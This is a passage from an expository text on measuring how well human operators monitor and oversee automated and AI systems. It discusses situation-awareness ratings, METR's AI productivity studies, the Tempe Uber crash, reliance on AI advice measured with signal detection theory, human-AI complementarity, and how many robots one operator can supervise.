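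Automating the selection of options lowered workload and raised situation awareness, but improved performance only slightly. Automating the execution of the chosen option helped performance most, but only under normal conditions. When the automation failed, people recovered less well if it had been carrying out the task for them. Performance was also significantly worse when the human and computer generated options together than when either did so alone, which fits Bainbridge's point that checking a computer's work takes effort.

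These results support conflicting design choices. Automating one part of the task helped routine performance, but people needed to keep doing that part themselves to recover well. Automating a different part reduced workload and improved awareness. The experiment used thirty people and a laboratory task, so the size of these effects may not carry over to trained operators. But it shows why a good awareness score cannot replace a test of recovery.

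### Asking operators to rate themselves

Self-ratings of awareness are much easier to collect than SAGAT scores, and can be used after real operations as well as in simulators. One common questionnaire, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, combines three ratings:

awareness = understanding − (demand − supply)

Demand is how much attention the situation required, and supply is how much the operator had available. Each is rated from 1 to 7 in the short version, so scores run from −5 to 13.

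Suppose two operators each supervise an identical machine, and both machines fail silently. One operator hasn't noticed, and rates understanding at 6, demand at 2 and supply at 5, for a score of 9. The other has noticed and is struggling to work out the cause, and rates understanding at 4, demand at 6 and supply at 6, for a score of 4. The operator who missed the failure gets the better score, partly because people cannot report what they don't know they have missed. The formula makes this worse because low demand raises the score, and missing a failure makes demand seem low.

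Ratings of control can have a similar problem. For *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) put 24 drivers from a Dutch university in a simulator with a virtual-reality headset. The car overtook slower traffic on a two-lane road at a fixed 50 km/h, so the drivers could only steer. After one manual trial, each driver did eight automated trials, four in each of two modes. In shared control, the driver and the automation both applied force to the steering wheel continuously. In traded control, the driver gained full authority by turning the wheel firmly enough and kept it until about a second after letting go.

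In every automated trial, the car at some point steered towards a motorcycle without warning, as if it had not detected the motorcycle, and would have hit it if the driver had not intervened. After each trial, drivers rated statements such as "I felt that I had sufficient control over the automated vehicle" from 1 to 10. The researchers had predicted 15 links between these ratings and what the drivers did, and they confirmed one of them. Drivers felt less understood by the car when they and the automation were pushing the wheel in opposite directions (slope −0.34, p = 0.001).

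George and colleagues had also predicted that drivers who reacted faster would feel more in control, but slower reactions went with higher ratings of control (slope 0.24, p = 0.014). They suggest that a late reaction requires a larger correction, which may feel more like being in control. They point out that complacency, where drivers watch less carefully because they feel in control, would not explain why shared control had both the higher ratings of control and the faster reactions.

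This finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. With 15 predictions, a strict correction for multiple tests would require a p-value below about 0.003, which the result for steering conflict meets but the one for reaction time does not. The drivers had also been warned that the car might cause collisions, and they met a failure in every trial, so the experiment provides little evidence about unexpected failures. It does show fairly clearly that these ratings were a poor guide to behaviour. They were also a poor guide to the car, because drivers rated how well it understood their intentions when it was following a pre-recorded path and could not respond to them.

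### Believing that a tool helps

People can also misjudge whether automation is helping them. The clearest example is *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a study by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR recruited 16 experienced programmers to work on 246 real tasks, each taking about two hours, in software projects they had contributed to for five years on average. The programmers listed the tasks in advance, and a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each one.

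Before starting, the programmers predicted that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had cut that time by 20%. AI had actually increased it by 19% (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). Outside experts had also predicted reductions, with economists expecting 39% and machine learning researchers 38%.

The programmers could apparently record how long their work took, since the 19% figure is based on times they logged for each task. Their error was in judging how long the same task would have taken without AI, which they never got to see. Any operator who says that an automated aid saves time or effort is making the same kind of comparison.

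Such errors can go in either direction. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes an earlier trial in which programmers did a small standardised task 56% faster with an AI assistant, but estimated their gain at about 35%. Researchers therefore cannot correct self-reports by subtracting a fixed amount. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of research on AI coding assistants, concludes that the apparent size of the benefit depends partly on how researchers measure it, and warns against treating perceived and measured effects as interchangeable.

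The slowdown finding is out of date. In a second experiment, which began in August 2025, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task times by 18% for ten of the original programmers and by 4% for 47 new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because many people no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One participant finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR believes the true benefit is probably larger than its estimates. As people come to depend on a tool, it gets harder to measure how they would perform without it, which an operator's employer would also want to know before the tool fails.

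METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026. The median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, but to produce only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 result, reported the smallest gains in value. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could inspect the work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

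In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), all participants spent eight hours speeding up the same piece of software, with either a newer or an older AI model assigned at random. This design avoids self-report and the problem of people choosing their tasks. Participants with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The study compares two AI models, so it doesn't show how people would have done without AI.

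### Where the eyes go and how attention fades

An eye tracker or a camera can record where operators look without asking them. Researchers usually calculate the share of time spent looking at the road or at a particular display, the length of each glance away, and the time between an event and the first look at it. The length of each glance away matters at least as much as the total time spent looking away. A single 20-second glance away from the road is far more dangerous than 20 one-second glances spread over a minute. American guidelines issued in 2013 therefore recommend that most glances at an in-car device last no more than two seconds.

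Gaze data are stronger evidence of inattention than of attention, because an operator who is looking at a phone cannot be reading the instruments, but one who is looking at the instruments may be thinking about something else.

Vigilance is the ability to keep noticing rare events over time. The psychologist Norman Mackworth devised the classic test in the 1940s to study radar operators. People watched a pointer move around a dial in steps and reported its occasional double steps. They missed more of these after the first half hour, which is the source of Bainbridge's half-hour limit on effective monitoring.

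A rising miss rate can have two causes. The operator may have become worse at telling events from non-events, or only more reluctant to report one. Counting false alarms as well as misses separates them. Suppose an operator at first detects 90% of events and raises a false alarm on 10% of non-events. An hour later, the operator detects only 70%, but the false alarm rate has fallen to 2%. The standard measure of sensitivity, d′, is the difference between the two rates after converting each to a position on a normal curve:

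d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

This gives 1.28 + 1.28 ≈ 2.6 at the start and 0.52 + 2.05 ≈ 2.6 an hour later. The operator can still tell events from non-events just as well, but the miss rate has tripled because the operator has become more cautious about reporting events. Telling operators to report anything doubtful might help, but it would help much less if they had stopped looking.

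### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber employed an operator to sit in the driver's seat, watch the road and take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the operator's attention in unusual detail and published the results in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

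A camera facing the operator showed that she spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. On an earlier pass along the same stretch of road, she looked down continuously for 26.5 seconds, long enough for a car to travel about a third of a mile at the 45 mph speed limit. She looked down again about 6 seconds before the crash, looked up about 1 second before impact, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian.

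The car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her correctly or predicted her path. It determined 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed it to hold back hard braking for one second in such cases, partly to give the operator a chance to take over. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see the pedestrian and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

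The operator told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, which was part of her job, and that her personal phone was in her purse. The camera footage alone might not have settled this, since she would have looked away from the road to use either device. But the tablet had recorded no input from her and shown no alerts just before the crash, and a streaming service's records showed that her account had been playing a television programme for the whole trip. The NTSB needed the footage, the tablet data and the streaming records to work out what she had been doing.

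Uber had camera footage from its test cars, but supervisors rarely watched it. The company could not document how often it made spot checks, and said the checks usually followed a report of a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, dismissing nine and retraining the other nine. That count mostly reflects who was reported, so it is a poor measure of how common phone use was. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed footage of this operator before the crash. If her earlier trips were like the last one, a supervisor who checked ten random moments from one of them would, on average, have seen her looking down in about three.

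The measures that Uber did act on showed no problem. The operator had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode and had never been reprimanded. A few months earlier, she had received a performance award for professionalism, collaboration and initiative. About five months before the crash, Uber had also stopped assigning each car a second person, who might have noticed the phone.

When testing resumed, Uber went back to two people per car and installed cameras that sound a chime and send a report to a supervisor if the operator looks away for several seconds. Gaze can then serve as a leading indicator of risk, as well as evidence for investigators.

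### A cause or a label?

The NTSB attributed the operator's distraction to automation complacency, which it describes as a drop in performance caused by inadequate monitoring of an automated system. Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel had argued in 2004 against explanations of this kind, because terms like "complacency" and "loss of situation awareness" often just rename what they are supposed to explain. If complacency means inadequate monitoring, it can't explain why an operator monitored badly.

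John Flach had made the same complaint about situation awareness in 1995. Investigators conclude that a crew lost awareness because it responded wrongly, then use the loss of awareness to explain the response. This reasoning is circular, so no accident could count against it. It also tends to end investigations too early. Saying that the crew at Schiphol lost awareness of the autothrottle's mode would be true, but it would leave out how poorly the cockpit displayed that mode.

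Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens defended these concepts in 2008, arguing that situation awareness differs from performance because researchers can check it separately against the true state of the world. A pilot may know exactly what is happening and still choose the wrong action, or know very little and choose the right one by luck. SAGAT was designed to make this distinction by having operators answer questions before anyone knows how the trial will turn out.

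Both sides have a point, depending on when awareness was measured. Awareness inferred from an accident is only a label, but awareness measured beforehand is a possible cause. Researchers can test it by checking whether operators with higher scores handle a later failure better than equally skilled operators with lower scores. The same goes for complacency. The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that rarely fail, and experiments could refute that claim. It is less certain that this explains the Tempe crash, because drivers also look at phones in cars with no automation. The gaze record shows that the operator was not watching the road, but it cannot show whether she would have watched it if she had needed to intervene more often.

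## Whether operators follow good advice and reject bad advice

An operator can watch a machine closely and still follow its advice when that advice is wrong. To measure how often this happens, researchers need to know, for each case, what the machine advised, what the operator decided and what the right answer was.

### Four possible outcomes

In an invented example, an AI tells a radiologist whether each of 1,000 X-rays shows a fracture. Its advice is right for 950 of them.

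| | Radiologist follows | Radiologist overrides | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice right | 940 | 10 | 950 |
| Advice wrong | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Total | 985 | 15 | 1,000 |

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. This radiologist over-relies in 45 of the 50 cases with incorrect advice (90%) and under-relies in 10 of the 950 cases with correct advice (about 1%).

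The radiologist agrees with the AI 98.5% of the time, but their joint accuracy is 94.5%. Joint accuracy counts the 940 cases where the radiologist followed right advice and the 5 where they overrode wrong advice, which gave the right answer because there are only two possible answers. The AI alone would have scored 95%. The radiologist caught only 10% of its errors and introduced twice as many errors as they caught.

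The agreement rate doesn't measure whether operators overrode good or bad advice. Joint accuracy would have been 96.5% if all 15 overrides had been of wrong advice and 93.5% if all 15 had been of right advice, but agreement would have been 98.5% in both cases. Even so, several studies measured only accuracy, agreement with the AI or how often people switched to its answer, so Raees and Papangelis excluded them from their review. Of the remaining 22 papers, 20 tested novices.

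The table also doesn't show whether the advice changed anybody's mind. A radiologist who accepts wrong advice may have been about to make the same mistake anyway. Some researchers therefore record the operator's own decision first, then show the advice and ask for a final decision. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts over-reliance only when the operator started with the right answer and gave it up for the AI's wrong one. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) turns such counts into two rates:

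- relative AI reliance: of the cases where the operator was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which the operator switched
- relative self-reliance: of the cases where the operator was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which the operator did not switch

Having operators decide before they see the advice gives better evidence about the advice's effect, but it is a different task from reading the advice straight away. *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* raises the possibility that deciding first changes how people see the advice.

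Averages of these rates can also hide large differences between situations. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering questions with AI help gave up a correct answer for a wrong one only 1.7% of the time, and missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from the AI. But when several AIs agreed on a wrong answer, teams gave up a correct one more than 10% of the time. When one AI confirmed a team's wrong answer, the team missed 64.5% of its opportunities to correct it.

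### Sensitivity and bias

An operator may accept wrong advice because they can't tell that it is wrong, or because they are reluctant to override the machine. Signal detection theory, which also supplies the measure d′ used in vigilance research, separates the two. Here the event to detect is wrong advice. The radiologist's detection rate is 5/50, or 10%, and the false alarm rate is 10/950, or 1.05%. Sensitivity is

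d′ = z(0.10) − z(0.0105) = −1.28 + 2.31 ≈ 1.0

and response bias is

c = −½ × [z(0.10) + z(0.0105)] = −½ × (−1.28 − 2.31) ≈ 1.8

A d′ of 0 would mean the radiologist overrides right and wrong advice equally often. A positive c means the radiologist tends to accept advice, whether it is right or wrong.

Sensitivity (d′) and bias (c) need different remedies. To raise sensitivity, the radiologist needs better evidence about each case, such as a second view of the bone, or training on the kinds of fracture the AI gets wrong. Instructions and incentives mainly change bias. If the hospital tells the radiologist to be more sceptical, and c falls to 0 while d′ stays the same, the radiologist catches 35 of the 50 errors but overrides correct advice 289 times, and joint accuracy drops to about 70%. If d′ instead rose to 3 and c stayed at its original value, the radiologist would catch only 19 errors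 but override almost no correct advice, and joint accuracy would be about 97%.

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives a formula for the best bias. If only the costs of mistakes matter, the operator should override when the evidence is at least β times as likely if the advice is wrong as if it is right, where

β = (share of advice that is right / share that is wrong) × (cost of overriding right advice / cost of accepting wrong advice)

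The corresponding bias is c = ln β / d′. If both mistakes are equally bad, β is 0.95/0.05 = 19, and the best c is about 2.9. The radiologist's bias is only 1.8, so they would be slightly more accurate if they overrode the AI even less often, although they already accept 90% of its wrong advice. A radiologist with a sensitivity of 1.0 can contribute almost nothing when the AI is right 95% of the time.

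The answer changes if accepting wrong advice does more harm than overriding right advice. If it does 19 times as much, β is 1 and the best c is 0. If each needless override counts as one unit of harm, the radiologist's present behaviour causes 45 × 19 + 10 = 865 units, and the sceptical behaviour about 578. Whether a bias of 1.8 is too trusting or too suspicious therefore depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

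Real operators often lean towards rejecting advice instead. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people, in tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. The AI was right 77% of the time. People adopted its advice in 34% of cases when it correctly disagreed with their first answer, and in 20% when it wrongly disagreed. Those averages correspond to a sensitivity of about 0.4, meaning that people barely distinguished good advice from bad, and a bias of about −0.6 on the scale used for the radiologist, meaning that they tended to reject both.

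Berger and colleagues define a hit as accepting correct advice, so they would report that bias as positive. Anyone comparing studies has to check this definition, since the sign of c depends on it. Berger and colleagues also looked at conditions in which the AI explained its answer, and found no clear overall increase in sensitivity.

### Testing with planted errors

Joint performance depends on how often the machine errs, even if the operator's behaviour doesn't change. Suppose the radiologist still catches 10% of errors and overrides 1.05% of right advice, but the AI is wrong 20% of the time. Joint accuracy is then 81.2%, above the AI's 80%. At these rates, the radiologist raises accuracy if the AI errs more than about 9.5% of the time and lowers it if the AI errs less often. A claim that human review "adds value" therefore applies to one version of the machine and may stop being true when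 the machine improves.

Over-reliance is also hard to measure when the AI rarely errs. A radiologist who catches 5 of 50 errors could plausibly have a true detection rate anywhere from about 3% to 22%. If the radiologist had caught none, d′ would be infinite, so researchers usually add half a case to the number caught and one to the total. An AI that errs once in 1,000 cases would need 50,000 cases to make 50 errors.

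Planting errors in a test can change operators' behaviour, because people report what they are looking for less readily, and miss more of it, when it is rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of white blood cells. When 10% of the images showed a cancerous cell, the students missed about half of them.

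Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment with 290 users of an app for labelling medical images. Users received feedback on a third of the images, which had known answers. Throughout the experiment, 20% of the other images showed cancerous cells. When the researchers raised the share of cancerous cells among the feedback images from 20% to 50%, users missed fewer cancerous cells in the other images but raised more false alarms. These users were not checking AI advice, but the result suggests that planted errors could make operators more suspicious of everything else in a test.

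Breast screening shows a similar pattern. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists read a set of mammograms with far more cancers than usual. Without AI, they found a markedly larger share of the cancers than the original screening had, and wrongly flagged more healthy women. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* points out that extra cancers may make readers more vigilant, so the rate at which they correct errors is not an estimate for ordinary screening. Comparisons between two ways of presenting the AI's advice are more reliable, because both groups of cases contain the same extra cancers.

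However, doctors in one experiment often accepted bad advice even though the system made frequent errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the experiment, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. The review warns against applying these figures directly to practice.

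Evaluators can reweight test results to match the machine's normal error rate. They multiply the rate at which the operator follows good advice by the expected number of right cases, and the rate at which the operator rejects bad advice by the expected number of wrong cases. This doesn't account for any change in the operator's behaviour when errors are rarer. An operator who catches 40% of errors when one case in three is wrong may catch far fewer after a month without any.

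### What trust questionnaires predict

Asking operators whether they trust a machine is much easier than planting errors. The standard questionnaire, the Checklist for Trust between People and Automation, has 12 statements. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, airport screeners rated statements such as "The system is reliable" from 1 to 7. The study also measured how often they went along with the machine when it reported a banned item and when it reported none.

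Trust and reliance are related, but measuring one is not a substitute for measuring the other. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies that measured both and found that the correlation across people was quite low on average. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) studied 17 US military aviators as they did several simulated flight tasks at once, with automation available for each. Neither general trust in technology nor trust measured after each trial predicted how much they used the automation. They were more likely to follow prompts to use it when their workload was high.

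Seventeen people are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, and other studies have found one. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.43 between questionnaire scores and following an AI's recommendations, so the scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, the correlations were 0.59 and 0.67 in two groups. The strength of the relationship probably depends on the task, including how freely people can ignore the machine.

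Trust ratings can also stay the same when a machine's reliability changes. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, the automation became more reliable for one group and less reliable for another. The first group used its advice more and the second used it less, but neither group's trust ratings changed.

An experiment with teachers shows that people's attitudes to AI can differ from their behaviour. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave education experts identical student work with a deliberately wrong mark, randomly labelled as coming from a person or an AI. *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the experts were more likely to accept an unfairly harsh mark if they thought it came from an AI.

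Following advice is only good when the advice is correct, so even a questionnaire that perfectly predicted how often people do so would not show whether they should have. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) makes this argument about both the 12-item checklist and a newer three-item version. Scores on both change when researchers make a system more or less trustworthy, so they are reasonable measures of trust, but they cannot show whether someone has good judgement. Trust scores are more useful for explaining why people avoid a tool than for deciding whether they can safely supervise it.

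### Better than either alone

Complementarity means that the human and the machine perform better together than either does alone. This is a stricter test than whether the machine helps the human. Suppose a radiologist scores 85% alone and 94.5% with advice from an AI that scores 95% alone. The advice helps the radiologist, but the pair is not complementary because the AI scores higher alone.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023 and expressed the differences in performance as numbers of standard deviations (Hedges' g). Overall, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better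 (g = −0.54).

They illustrate this with two tasks from the same experiment. The AI alone was right 73% of the time on both. In identifying birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. That would make complementarity harder to achieve as AI improves, at least when a person has the final say over every case.

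The 2024 analysis mostly covered older kinds of AI. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a successor in *AutoAnalysis*, limited to generative AI. AI agents find the papers and extract the data, which cover 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. As in 2024, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). Removing outlying experiments reduces the shortfall to g = −0.20. The confidence interval overlaps with the one from 2024, so this is not good evidence that combinations have become worse.

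Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, about 9%, included the AI working alone. The rest could show that AI helped people, but not whether people improved on what the AI did alone. The baseline also makes combinations look slightly worse than they are, because picking the higher of two noisy scores tends to overstate how well the better performer does. That bias is probably too small to explain the whole shortfall.

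*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) suggests why combinations of people and AI disappoint. AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading. If a doctor and an AI both suspect disease because of the same shadow on an X-ray, their agreement is weaker evidence than two separate signs would be. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues conclude that, unless these mistakes can be corrected, it is almost always best to give a case to either a radiologist or the AI alone, rather than to a radiologist with AI advice.

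In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, again found that people gave AI predictions too little weight. They also found that people made less effort when the AI was confident. Operators may therefore ignore much of the good advice and still check least carefully when the machine is confident but wrong.

Changing the decision procedure may work better than trying to change how operators respond to advice. Berger and colleagues propose having a person and an AI judge each case separately, with a second person deciding when they disagree. In simulations using existing data, this procedure was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate than giving people advice. The second person had to decide 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task.

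However, this procedure did worse when the AI was wrong. In those cases, the second person rejected the AI's answer in only 47% of ties, while people who saw the AI's advice after making their own decision rejected 80% of wrong answers. People and AI tend to find the same cases difficult, so a fresh opinion often repeats the AI's mistake. Accuracy was about 10 points higher than with advice when the AI was right and about 12 points lower when it was wrong. The procedure was more accurate on average because the AI was usually right. A hospital that cared mainly about catching the AI's mistakes could reasonably choose to show people the advice instead, despite the lower average accuracy.

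### Testing the AI with and without its users

AI developers mostly test their systems without human users. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this steers development towards replacing people and neglects abilities that matter only when somebody is using the system, such as asking a useful question or admitting uncertainty. They cite research showing that a more accurate AI can make a human-AI team perform worse, because people find it harder to predict when the AI will fail. They also note that tests of whether AI could help someone build a weapon already measure a person and an AI together, because testing the AI alone would underestimate the danger.

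The proposed starting point is a set of real software problems, tackled in four ways: by people alone, by AI alone, by people and AI working at the same time, and by people and AI taking turns. Researchers would record how often people were right to accept or override the AI, and would test people's unaided skill before and after.

The main objections are that such tests are slow and expensive, and that differences between people make the results noisy. Kulveit and colleagues suggest testing every system on its own, using simulated users during development, and bringing in real participants as the system approaches deployment. The simulated users are the weakest part of this plan, as the researchers partly acknowledge. AI models that imitate people probably underrepresent fatigue and bias, which are among the main reasons operators accept wrong advice.

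Kulveit and colleagues want to keep standalone tests, and there are good reasons to do so. Without one, nobody can tell whether the radiologist's 94.5% is better or worse than the AI alone. Standalone tests also provide examples of the AI's real mistakes, which are better than invented ones for testing operators. And if operators accept 90% of wrong advice, most of the AI's errors will become the team's errors, so the AI's own error rate is a large part of the risk.

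## One operator supervising many machines

When one person looks after several machines, one may go without help because the operator is busy with another. Designers need to know how many machines one person can handle. The usual estimate uses two measurements. Neglect time is how long a machine performs acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to restore acceptable performance, including the time to work out what the machine is doing.

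### Fan-out

Suppose a warehouse robot works for 60 seconds before it needs new instructions, and giving them takes the operator 15 seconds. While the first robot works, the operator has time to attend to four others, so one person can handle five. This number is called fan-out:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich also use attention demand, the share of the operator's time that one robot takes up. In this example, each robot needs 15 seconds out of every 75, or 20%, so five robots take up all of the operator's time. Olsen and Wood point out in *Fan-out* that designers can raise the fan-out by making robots need help less often or by making help quicker to give. Doubling the neglect time to 120 seconds or halving the interaction time to 7.5 seconds would each raise it from five to nine.

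Now suppose the wireless network fails and stops all five robots at once, and restarting each one takes the operator 60 seconds. The last robot waits four minutes before the operator gets to it. The first robot restarts after one minute and needs routine instructions a minute later, when three others are still waiting to be restarted. If the operator takes them in order, the first robot waits three minutes for its instructions.

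If every intervention kept taking 60 seconds, the fan-out would fall to two, and five robots would need two and a half operators.

Almost none of this shows up in averages. In an eight-hour shift with one such failure, the operator would intervene about 1,900 times. The average intervention would take 15.1 seconds instead of 15, and the average wait would be about half a second, even though a robot could wait four minutes.

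### The missing waiting times

The formula also assumes that robots need help in perfect rotation. In practice, two may need it at the same moment, and one has to wait. Queueing theory can estimate how long. If neglect and interaction times vary randomly around their averages (with exponential distributions, the usual starting assumption), the chance that n out of N robots need help at a given moment is proportional to

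N! / (N − n)! × (interaction time / neglect time)ⁿ

With five robots, the chance that none needs help is 20%, so the operator is busy 80% of the time. The operator completes an intervention every 18.7 seconds on average, so each robot receives one about every 94 seconds. In that time, the robot works for 60 seconds, receives attention for 15 and waits for 19. Even in normal operation, with the operator idle a fifth of the time, the average wait is longer than the intervention.

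Queueing is only one way for a robot to lose time. Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Developing Performance Metrics for the Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, distinguish several:

- waiting in the queue, when the operator knows that a robot needs help but is busy with something else
- waiting because the operator has not noticed that the robot needs help
- waiting during the interaction, while the operator works out what to do
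- switching time, which the operator spends deciding which robot to help next

Switching takes up the operator's time, so it counts as part of interaction time. If each switch took 5 seconds in the warehouse, the fan-out would drop from five to four.

A robot waiting its turn for the operator's attention can look identical in a log to one whose problem the operator hasn't noticed, since in both cases the robot is stopped while the operator works on another one. Crandall and Cummings acknowledge that the two cases are hard to tell apart. But the cases need different remedies, because a better alarm helps an operator who hasn't noticed a problem and does little for one who already has too many to handle.

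One way to include waiting is to add it to the interaction time:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

The answer depends on the number of robots because waiting time does. These are the warehouse results, counting only time in the queue.

| Robots | Operator busy | Average wait | Fan-out from the revised formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55% | 7 seconds | 3.7 |
| 4 | 69% | 12 seconds | 3.2 |
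| 5 | 80% | 19 seconds | 2.8 |

By this formula, the operator can handle three robots but not four. That limit is probably too strict, because the formula counts the working time a robot loses in the queue as if it used the operator's time.

### Predicting how larger teams will do

Nobody can test every team size, so a useful measure should predict results for untested sizes. *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007) tests whether existing measures can do this and sorts them into three classes: interaction efficiency (how well the operator uses time with a robot), neglect efficiency (how well a robot performs when ignored) and attention allocation efficiency (how well the operator divides attention among robots).

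Twelve people, most of them students, each completed six eight-minute sessions with two, four, six or eight simulated robots. The robots explored an unknown maze and carried objects out of it. To pick up an object, the participant had to find a city on a map of the United States, a task that stood in for identifying something on video. At the end of each session, the maze blew up and destroyed any robots still inside. The score was objects collected minus robots lost.

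Participants collected more objects as their teams grew to six robots, after which the number levelled off. Teams of six and eight collected only about three more objects than teams of two, although they fetched more of the distant ones. They also lost more robots than the smaller teams, which a count of objects alone would not show. Crandall and Cummings put the best team size at four to six and note that it depends on how much a robot is worth compared with an object.

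As robot teams grew, interaction time hardly changed, but neglect time rose sharply. People with few robots had time to spare and kept changing the robots' routes, which cut neglect periods short. People with many robots sent them deeper into the maze and left them alone until they arrived. Neglect time therefore partly reflected how busy the operator was, although in the simple formula it is a fixed property of the machine.

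This undermined the predictions of fan-out. Crandall and Cummings estimated fan-out with four methods, using measurements from one team size at a time. One of the methods, from *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005), also considers how well the robots perform. The correct fan-out was four to six robots.

| Method | Estimated fan-out |
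|---|---|
| Average number of active robots | Rose with the size of the team measured; about 4 from teams of eight |
| Neglect time / interaction time + 1 | Rose with the size of the team measured; between 4 and 6 only from teams of six or eight |
| The same formula with waiting time added | Fairly consistent, but too low |
| Times combined with the robots' performance | 3 from teams of two, four or eight; 5 from teams of six |

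They then built a simulation using measures from all three classes, including how operators chose which robot to help. Its predictions followed the general trend but were slightly pessimistic. They were reasonably accurate for the team size at which the measurements were taken and less accurate for sizes further from it, particularly when the measurements came from teams of two robots. This is a problem for companies, which tend to start with few machines per operator and want to know how many more each person could supervise.

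The study was small, and its robots always had exact position data, so the numbers themselves will not carry over to other systems. Because the robots worked independently, the study also can't show what happens when one cause stops many machines or when the machines get in each other's way.

### Remote help for robotaxis

Robotaxi companies face the same problem on a larger scale. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote assistance staff were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. They only answer requests and don't monitor the vehicles continuously, and a vehicle can reject their advice.

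That is about 43 vehicles per person, or fewer if some are off the road. By the simple formula, the time between requests from each vehicle would have to be at least 42 times as long as a staff member spends handling one. If a request took 30 seconds to handle, each vehicle would have to go at least 21 minutes between requests.

Outsiders can't check this. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a March 2026 report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, found that all seven American companies it questioned refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene.

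During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, many Waymo vehicles requested remote help at once. The vehicles treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company adopted these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and that they had worked during smaller outages. This time its vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, and the "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog.

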